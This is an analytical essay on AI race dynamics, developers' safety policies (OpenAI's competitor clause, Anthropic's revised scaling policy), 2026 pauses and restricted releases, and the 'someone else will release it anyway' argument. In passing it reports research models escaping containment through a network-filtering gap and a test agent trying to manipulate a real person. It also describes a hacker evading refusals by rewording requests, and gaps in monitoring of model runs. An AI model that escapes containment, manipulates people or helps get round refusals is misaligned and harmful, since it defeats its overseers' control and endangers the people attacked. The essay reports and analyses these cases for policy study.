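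The model also has a single prize for coming first. In practice, several AI companies sell similar products, and customers can switch when a better one appears. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that even a government that won the race would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If second place is worth more, *e* is smaller. With a lead of 0.1, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5. In Gan's model, too, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

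Finally, the model assumes that a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than it harms everyone else. Courts could change that by making the responsible company pay. If it pays a penalty *p*, measured on the same scale as the prize, the leader's safety becomes (Δ + *p*(1 + Δ))/(*e* + *p*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* and *p* both at 0.5, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.65. Without the penalty, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. But a penalty works only if someone can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. The damage from a pandemic would exceed what any developer could pay, and it may be hard to prove which open-weight model an attacker used.

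### When could competition make developers safer?

Competition can raise safety if customers notice unsafe products and avoid them. A bank choosing an AI agent wants one that won't leak its data or obey instructions hidden in an email, so developers have a reason to compete on those protections. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse, because the victims are usually other people. Some may even prefer a model that refuses less. The incentive to pay for these safeguards is probably weakest in biology, where few customers would connect their choice of chatbot with the risk of a pandemic. It is a little stronger in cybersecurity, since attackers may use a developer's model against its own customers.

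Rivals can also restrain each other when they share a serious risk. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a firm with no competitor would race at any constant disaster rate below (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example above, while two competing firms can sustain a safe pace at rates of 0.5 or higher. At a rate of 0.7, a monopolist would race, but two rivals could hold each other back. When both firms advance together, each one's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so they lose less by slowing down than a monopolist would. They might still race, and avoiding that requires each firm to see the other's progress soon enough to respond.

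Competing companies may each spend too little on safety even if all of them would prefer to spend more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, which companies may have to cooperate to solve. It would be easiest to solve where precautions cost little, second place is still profitable, and companies can check that their rivals keep their promises.

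## Have developers lowered their safety standards to keep up?

At least one developer has lowered its written safety standards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, citing competition as one of the reasons. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, though there is no public sign that it has used this provision. Both companies also slowed their own work later in the year, at considerable cost. Most of the pressure they describe comes from rivalry among leading developers, and there is little evidence that open-weight releases caused any of it.

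Published policies are the strongest evidence of whether developers have lowered their standards, but they show only what a company allows itself to do. A company's explanation for a change helps show its motive, although competition can also be a convenient excuse. Timing is the weakest evidence, because a company that loosens a rule shortly before a launch may have done so for another reason.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

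OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's published safety policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. It defines two levels of dangerous capability in both biology and hacking. A "High" model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

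A short section on marginal risk deals with rivals. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets itself three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
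- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

If every developer had this clause, standards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but not below them, because each company must keep stricter standards than the rival it is responding to. That minimum could be very low when the rival publishes open weights. Nobody can monitor or ban private users of a downloaded model, so almost any closed model with working filters would count as "more protective". The first condition would then be almost the only limit, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

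In its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to these decisions, so outsiders might never learn how much rivals' models influenced them. The test for High capability in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's model count as less capable. It can still affect how much protection OpenAI thinks the model needs.

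### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it could not. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

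Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one careful developer stops while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise over what it expected competitors to do, and it does not point to any particular dangerous release.

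Anthropic's public explanations were similar. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements are unusually direct evidence that competition influenced a safety policy, since the company had little to gain from admitting it.

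The new policy still contains promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is well ahead | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
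| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

OpenAI starts with a strict requirement and may relax it if a rival is careless. Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful. A single careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from that promise unless Anthropic is clearly ahead. Competitors may rarely all be careful at once. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of qualifying as careful, for example, all five would qualify only about a third of the time.

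The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that was dangerous only in biology or hacking would not trigger them. Anthropic separately promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will maintain or improve its present protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These protections include filters, access controls and security for the weights.

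thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all developers' promises worthless. The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But a promise to consider pausing gives outsiders much less to hold the company to.

### Smaller changes and their timing

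Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before. In October 2024, it extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter schedule had made teams prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. It also stopped requiring protection against distillation for less capable models. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching it.

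The change of 14 May 2025 looks more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the requirement to one it could meet by launch day. But Anthropic gave a reason specific to biology. It expected most of the danger to come from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, while few employees would be capable of theft. That argument is reasonable, and the dates alone are not enough to establish whether it was Anthropic's real reason.

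### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a broader condition than OpenAI's. The company wrote that some precautions do little for society unless all relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

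Meta's 2025 policy counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe depended on it. If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model could therefore drop out of that category without Meta relaxing its policy. xAI's August 2025 framework said its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. That limit does not depend on what rivals release, although xAI could change it by rewriting the framework.

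METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the features that developers' policies share, but notes that each policy takes a distinct approach. These differences matter because a company can keep its commitment to halt while making the conditions for halting easier or harder to meet.

### Do competitor clauses lower standards?

A developer can make a good case for such a clause. If attackers can already use a rival's model that lacks safeguards, strict filters on OpenAI's model may stop very few of them while blocking legitimate users. Closed models' filters blocked the investigators at Hugging Face in this way. A public clause with conditions is also better than a rigid promise that the company quietly breaks. And a company that promised to stop regardless of what others did might lose its customers to a less careful one.

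The objection is that the least careful developer ends up setting the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework singled out the clause on competitors. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 30% of dangerous requests, and the first two lower their rates to 31%, just above the third. The most careful developer would then let through 69% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. This would add little risk only if nearly every attacker had already switched to the least protected model.

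OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large relaxation unless nearly all attackers had switched. But the company makes this estimate itself, despite its commercial interest in the answer and usually with poor information about its rival's safeguards. An outside body could judge the claim more credibly. OpenAI does require itself to acknowledge its reasoning publicly, which is more than most of these policies offer.

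### Shorter tests and thinner reports

The clearest report of shortened testing comes from the Financial Times, which wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. In a framework published that month, which supports part of this reply, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. Those studies, which include laboratory trials and outside evaluations, happen when its safety group asks for them.

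Automation can make a test faster without making it worse, but it works better for some dangers than for others. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, whereas learning whether a model helps a beginner with laboratory work takes months. Faster releases are therefore a bigger problem for testing in biology, where developers have to rely more on written questions that may not predict what people can do in the laboratory.

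Safety reports have also arrived late or contained little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of how it had tested the model, some weeks later. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. That model's card had only a handful of very sparse pages on safety, according to the newsletter Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. A company that publishes a poor report may still have tested its model well, but outsiders can't tell.

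### Security given up for speed

The evidence about security is better, because several organisations have described their own failings. The table separates the failings they admitted from the reasons they or others gave for them.

| Failing | Who described it | Was speed the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did not monitor every internal run in which models used tools | OpenAI | OpenAI did not say so; it had concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest |
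| Anthropic would need "extreme" measures to stop states from stealing its weights | Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic | Yes; he thought such measures incompatible with rapid development in the near term |
| AISI lacked precise controls on models' internet use during tests, and an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person | AISI | Yes; models were improving so fast that it built harder tests first |
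| OpenAI staff had difficulty giving safety enough priority | Current and former employees, speaking to Wired | Yes; they blamed pressure to ship models and products |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left open a flaw that exposed their models' hidden reasoning | Outside researchers, who found that someone had first reported it in May | Transformer's editor drew this conclusion; no company is reported to have said so |

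Karnofsky's statement is the strongest evidence that a developer accepted weaker security to move quickly. It does not show that anyone has stolen Anthropic's weights. AISI's admission is just as frank, but AISI is a public body that sells no models, so its case shows that rapid progress can strain the people who test models as well as the companies competing to build them.

The gap in monitoring had serious consequences at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. The employees' testimony makes commercial pressure a plausible cause, but it concerns OpenAI's priorities in general and doesn't establish that a rush to release a product caused this omission.

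A reorganisation at OpenAI is harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, OpenAI had divided the work by subject. That could have weakened oversight if nobody considered the risks together, or strengthened it if the specialists were closer to the models, and the reporting lines alone don't show which happened.

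### What employees said about the pressure

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were worried about strong competition between companies while AI was speeding up AI research.

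This testimony is valuable because the signatories know the pressure firsthand, and many of them would lose money if their companies slowed down. But the letter's central request does not describe any test that a company skipped or safeguard that it removed. The letter is therefore stronger evidence that people in the industry feel unable to choose a safe speed alone than that they have already chosen an unsafe one.

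Some signatories also had the authority to slow their own companies. Asking for government help fits the collective action problem in the race models, although it also spares them from acting first. Three weeks later, Pachocki told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the sector and prepare for similar developments elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives.

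### Pauses and delays

Developers have also slowed down when they could have continued. The main cases in 2026 differ in how much work stopped:

| Developer and date | What it held back | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported in July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks, after it failed in new ways | Limited access, once OpenAI had added tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests |
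| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3's weights, for a planned two weeks | Access for selected security partners |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training without live internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

The July case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The August pause was larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for successful attempts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

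OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. With a fixed computing budget, it could do about 17% less of that work. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These are substantial precautions for a company under pressure to move fast, though OpenAI introduced them after its models had attacked another company.

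Astra was also the first real test of OpenAI's promise, in its 2025 framework, to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level. On 18 August, it said that many Astra workloads remained paused while others continued under stricter security. This fulfilled the promise only if the new rules amounted to the missing standard for Critical models. OpenAI had to write that standard just when it needed to apply it, which put it in a poor position to judge its own work.

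OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for release. The rating delayed the Astra models but did not keep them off the market, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now one of the strongest public models. In August, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which governs the company's own practices, while a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on rules that would require a structured safety argument before major training continued. The revised Preparedness Framework will show whether OpenAI has kept the competitor clause.

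TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another incident in September, in which a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and got out of its restricted environment. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. By November, the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

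Anthropic acted later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's main training, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

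The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the time Anthropic gave up. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so it recovers some of the lost progress when the large run starts. Another is that its competitors do not have to wait. The estimate covers only when dangerous abilities arrive. The six weeks could matter more for Anthropic's own safety if its staff use them to fix problems that the next model would otherwise exploit.

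### Restricted releases

Some developers have limited access to a finished model instead of delaying its development. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, although the model's record hacking scores would have attracted many buyers. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders has two tiers. Members of the lower tier, DayBreak Blue, can use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking filters. Only the more exclusive tier, DayBreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model made for security work.

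In the simplest race model, a company with such a product would sell it as widely as possible. These restrictions are therefore evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution, though they may not last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the company was working to make Astra generally available and did not think powerful models should stay with "a chosen few". A developer that delays a wide release out of caution can still feel pressure to end the delay once a rival offers something similar.

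Z.ai's decision about GLM-5.3 shows that developers of open-weight models can restrict access too. Axios reported that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also opened a site for disclosing flaws that its models had found, more than 2,400 in all, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

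Two weeks is enough to fix some of those flaws, but not to update every machine that has them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it published the weights. Anthropic's later tests found that simple techniques often got past the released model's safeguards. The hold was a real precaution and gave cybersecurity defenders a short head start, but a similar delay would achieve much less in biology.

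### What part did open-weight releases play?

No leading closed developer has publicly said that it cut a particular test or safeguard because of an open-weight release. When Anthropic explained its February revision, it referred to competitors and to developers with weak protections, but did not distinguish open models from closed ones. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Wired blamed pressure to ship products. The leading closed developers are one another's nearest competitors, so rivalry among them is a simpler explanation than competition from open-weight models.

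Open models could still contribute to lower safety standards through competition with China, whose companies publish most of the strongest ones. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a government proposal, saying that delaying releases "by even a month may cede America's lead". This is a general argument for speed that would also apply to competition from closed Chinese models, and it doesn't show that Meta shortened any of its tests.

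In one case, weak security at closed developers may have helped open models. The flaw that companies left unfixed from May let outsiders recover a model's detailed reasoning, which is useful for distillation. The researchers found signs that Chinese companies had used such reasoning to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but called the evidence "suggestive but inconclusive".

Open releases could matter more in future because they closely match the conditions in competitor clauses. SecureBio estimated that Kimi K3 was about 8.1 months behind the best closed models in biology. That puts it near the closed models of late 2025, when several developers were already using extra biological safeguards. Yet Kimi K3 refused only 26.9% of hazardous biology requests, compared with more than 90% for leading closed models.

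A closed developer could argue that its clause covers this situation. In hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success against a protected test network would support a similar argument. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the open model had reached OpenAI's High level. That is difficult in biology, where developers added safeguards as a precaution, without proof of danger. OpenAI would also have to announce the change. If the announcement named an open-weight model, it would be the first direct evidence that an open release had led a closed developer to lower its safeguards.

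## Is "someone else will release it anyway" a good argument?

Competitor clauses rely on a much older argument, that refusing to do something harmful is pointless if somebody else will do it. In 2002, Britain's prime minister Tony Blair defended arms sales by saying the alternative was that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", a remark quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*. For a dangerous AI model, the argument has three steps:

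- another developer will soon publish a comparable model
- so this release changes little
- so holding it back has a cost and no benefit

Developers can use this argument to justify publishing weights or, if their models are closed, loosening safeguards. Critics also use it to oppose restrictions on who may use a model. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems.

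Uren's main example is the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies by giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and letting them do most of the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged his requests only ten times, and each time he reworded them and carried on. But this is weak evidence against the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic limited who could use that model, and rewording a request doesn't help someone who has no access.

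### Will somebody else release it?

Sometimes the rival can't do what people predict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discussed American companies' claim that if they did not sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, China would. The claim was wrong because China could not make those chips.

The prediction has been more accurate for AI models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other models to gain similar abilities. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that they had, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. The delay roughly matches the six-to-seven-month gap Barry estimated for hacking.

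A comparable model from another developer may not be a full substitute for the one withheld. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses release decisions mathematically and counts a model as a substitute only if it is good enough for a particular task. A model might match the withheld one at finding security flaws but be unable to carry out an intrusion. A published model may also be hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so a small group may have to wait until someone hosts the model for them.

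Commey points out that different people can get an equivalent model at different times. A state agency might steal a model, distil it or build its own, while a petty criminal has to wait for a public release. Suppose that, without publication, the agency has a 90% chance of getting an equivalent within a year and the criminal has a 5% chance. Publishing now would raise the agency's chance by 10 percentage points and the criminal's by 95. In this example, "someone else will release it anyway" is a good reason to discount the added risk from the agency, but not from the criminal.

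### How much difference a few months make

Even if a rival probably will publish soon, it doesn't follow that releasing now changes little. Suppose a developer looks 24 months ahead. It thinks a rival has a 90% chance of publishing an equivalent model in five months and otherwise never will. Releasing now exposes the public to the model for all 24 months. Holding back avoids five months of exposure if the rival publishes and all 24 if it doesn't, so on average releasing now adds

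0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 24 = 6.9 months.

That is well above zero but far less than 24 months. More than a third of it comes from the unlikely case in which nobody else publishes, so overconfidence that the rival will publish could make the estimate much too low.

| Chance that the rival publishes in five months | Exposure added by releasing now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 months |
| 90% | 6.9 months |
| 70% | 10.7 months |
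| 50% | 14.5 months |

How much 6.9 months matters depends on the harm a model could do in that time. In biology, even a small yearly risk of a pandemic can mean many expected deaths over a short period. If public access to a model raised that risk by 0.1 percentage points a year, near the low end of Greenblatt's guess, 6.9 months of access would mean about 17,000 expected deaths, assuming a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19. Holding the model back would avoid those deaths even if nobody used the time to prepare. However, legitimate users would also lose 6.9 months of the model's benefits, and this loss could easily outweigh the harm avoided if the model is only slightly dangerous.

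### What defenders would have to do with the time

Delaying a model's release may only postpone the damage from hacking. If criminals would launch the same attacks whenever the model was released, a five-month delay would achieve little unless defenders fixed their software in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what defenders did with early access to Mythos Preview. In roughly the first six weeks, about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had been fixed by 22 May. More fixes were expected, since most of the usual 90 days before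 disclosure remained, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

The limiting factor was therefore the number of people available to check and fix flaws, so a delay will achieve more if someone pays for that work. The fixes also have to reach users before attackers can reverse-engineer them, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that selected defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

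*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, and *λ* is the rate at which attackers get a substitute. If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help. If defenders need about five months (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers about a year (*λ* = 0.95), a five-month head start works about 55% of the time. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, a developer that promises a head start should be able to say how quickly defenders will use it.

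In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She agrees with Uren that governments can't contain a dangerous ability forever, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. But she criticises supporters of open models who make only that argument, since the danger remains whether or not restrictions work. She supports modest delays, combined with better forecasts of which abilities are coming.

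For cybersecurity, her suggestions include training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these suggestions as a sketch, not as expert advice. Five months might be enough to buy masks or tighten screening rules, but not to develop a new vaccine. A delay is most valuable when such work is already under way and defenders can finish a useful part of it before the delay ends.

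### When each developer decides alone

More developers make it more likely that somebody will publish a dangerous model, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

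The curse makes it more likely that someone else will release the model, but it also makes a rival's release poor evidence that the model is safe, since the rival may be the one that made the mistake. Even so, for any one of the five developers, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is only 34%. If the chance in the 24-month example were 34% instead of 90%, releasing now would add about 17.5 months of exposure.

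The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one publishes will be closer to 10%. But the model also leaves out commercial motives, which give developers another reason to judge their own releases safe.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, demand a stronger case before acting alone, or accept a group decision. In one version of their model, a sole agent should go ahead whenever it estimates that the benefit is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 times the typical error in the estimates, and with four, at least equal to that error. American microbiologists tried a group decision in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar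 the next year produced guidelines.

Some critics think this advice is too cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent, while *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own mistakes largely avoid the problem. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably opposed it, but reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. Acting alone is also harder to justify with open weights, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later but can't take it back once it is published.

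### A prediction that can make itself true

Suppose two developers would each publish a model only if they thought the other was at least 80% likely to publish. If both put the chance at 50%, neither publishes. If both put it at 90%, both publish, and each sees the other's release as proof that it was right. The outcomes differ only because the developers' expectations do, since the models are equally dangerous in both cases. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a similar self-fulfilling prophecy in the weakening of AI risk thresholds, the limits on how much risk a society will accept.

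A developer can also speed up a rival's release by giving the rival a model to copy. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the suspicion is correct, American companies' own models contributed to the progress at Z.ai that now makes those companies' caution look pointless. In that case, restricting access to a model could delay an equivalent, so a developer should not treat the five months in the example as fixed.

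Predictions about rivals can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and shared the idea with colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

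### Does being replaceable excuse a developer?

Philosophers have discussed replaceability mostly in connection with jobs. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that the difference you make in a job is what you do minus what your replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the worker's difference is one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if the next candidate would have caused at least as much pollution.

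MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But he does not extend the argument to careers such as contract killing, and it is strongest when the harm is an unintended side effect. He also accepts that integrity can count against a job. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George is offered work at a chemical weapons factory and knows a keener candidate will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse.

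The comparison with jobs fails because a developer that publishes a model doesn't stop its rival from publishing one too, whereas the engineer who takes the job keeps the next candidate from having it. Kuhn makes a similar point in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* about employers that hire every qualified person they can find, where a new recruit adds to the workforce without displacing anyone. A developer could still claim to be like Schindler if it filtered dangerous material out of its model and drew users away from a more dangerous one. Ordinary users might switch, but an attacker would choose the more dangerous model.

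If "someone else will release it anyway" were a complete excuse, two developers that released equivalent models on the same day could both escape blame, since each could truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. People seem to treat it as a partial excuse. *If not me, then who?* (2024), a psychology paper, proposes a model in which people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. Butterflies and Wheels goes further and says that even moral theories based on consequences can't justify the excuse. That seems too strong, because such theories have to compare an action with what would have happened otherwise. If a rival is likely to release a similar model, a developer can do less good by holding back, but it still has no excuse for skipping precautions that would prevent some harm.

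### When the argument works

The argument is strongest when an equivalent model is already public. In the 24-month example, the rival's chance of publishing becomes 100% and the wait becomes zero, so the new release adds no months of exposure. This holds only if attackers can find and run the existing model, and small increases in risk from many releases can still add up. The argument also no longer relies on a prediction that may only reflect developers' fears about one another.

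The argument is also strong when withholding a model mainly hurts legitimate users. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one doesn't make that state less capable, but it does deprive defenders of a tool. It therefore makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by less capable attackers or enough lasting damage. Hugging Face's investigators faced this problem when closed models refused to help them.

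Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when he widened the range of assumptions. The results show that neither openness nor caution is always best, even when attackers can find substitutes.

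Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the boldest recent defence. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, with more attacks but no fundamental change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster. In late October, after a run of serious software flaws came to light, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

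The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what a similar release in April would have done, because defenders had used Mythos Preview in the meantime to find and fix flaws. If that work helped, GLM-5.3 did less damage partly because Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back. A fairer test would be an open-weight model that reached a new level of hacking ability before defenders had used a closed model at that level.

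## Who wants limits on open weights, and what do the rules say?

The largest American AI companies all say they oppose a general ban on open-weight models. In 2026 they argued about narrower limits, such as restrictions on Chinese models, mandatory testing before release, and penalties for copying closed models. As of early December, developers in the United States and the European Union may still publish the weights of very capable models. Most of the proposed measures could delay or weaken future open models, but none could recall copies already downloaded.

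### The dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two responses that the Trump administration was reportedly considering. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to send the company American technology. The other was to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

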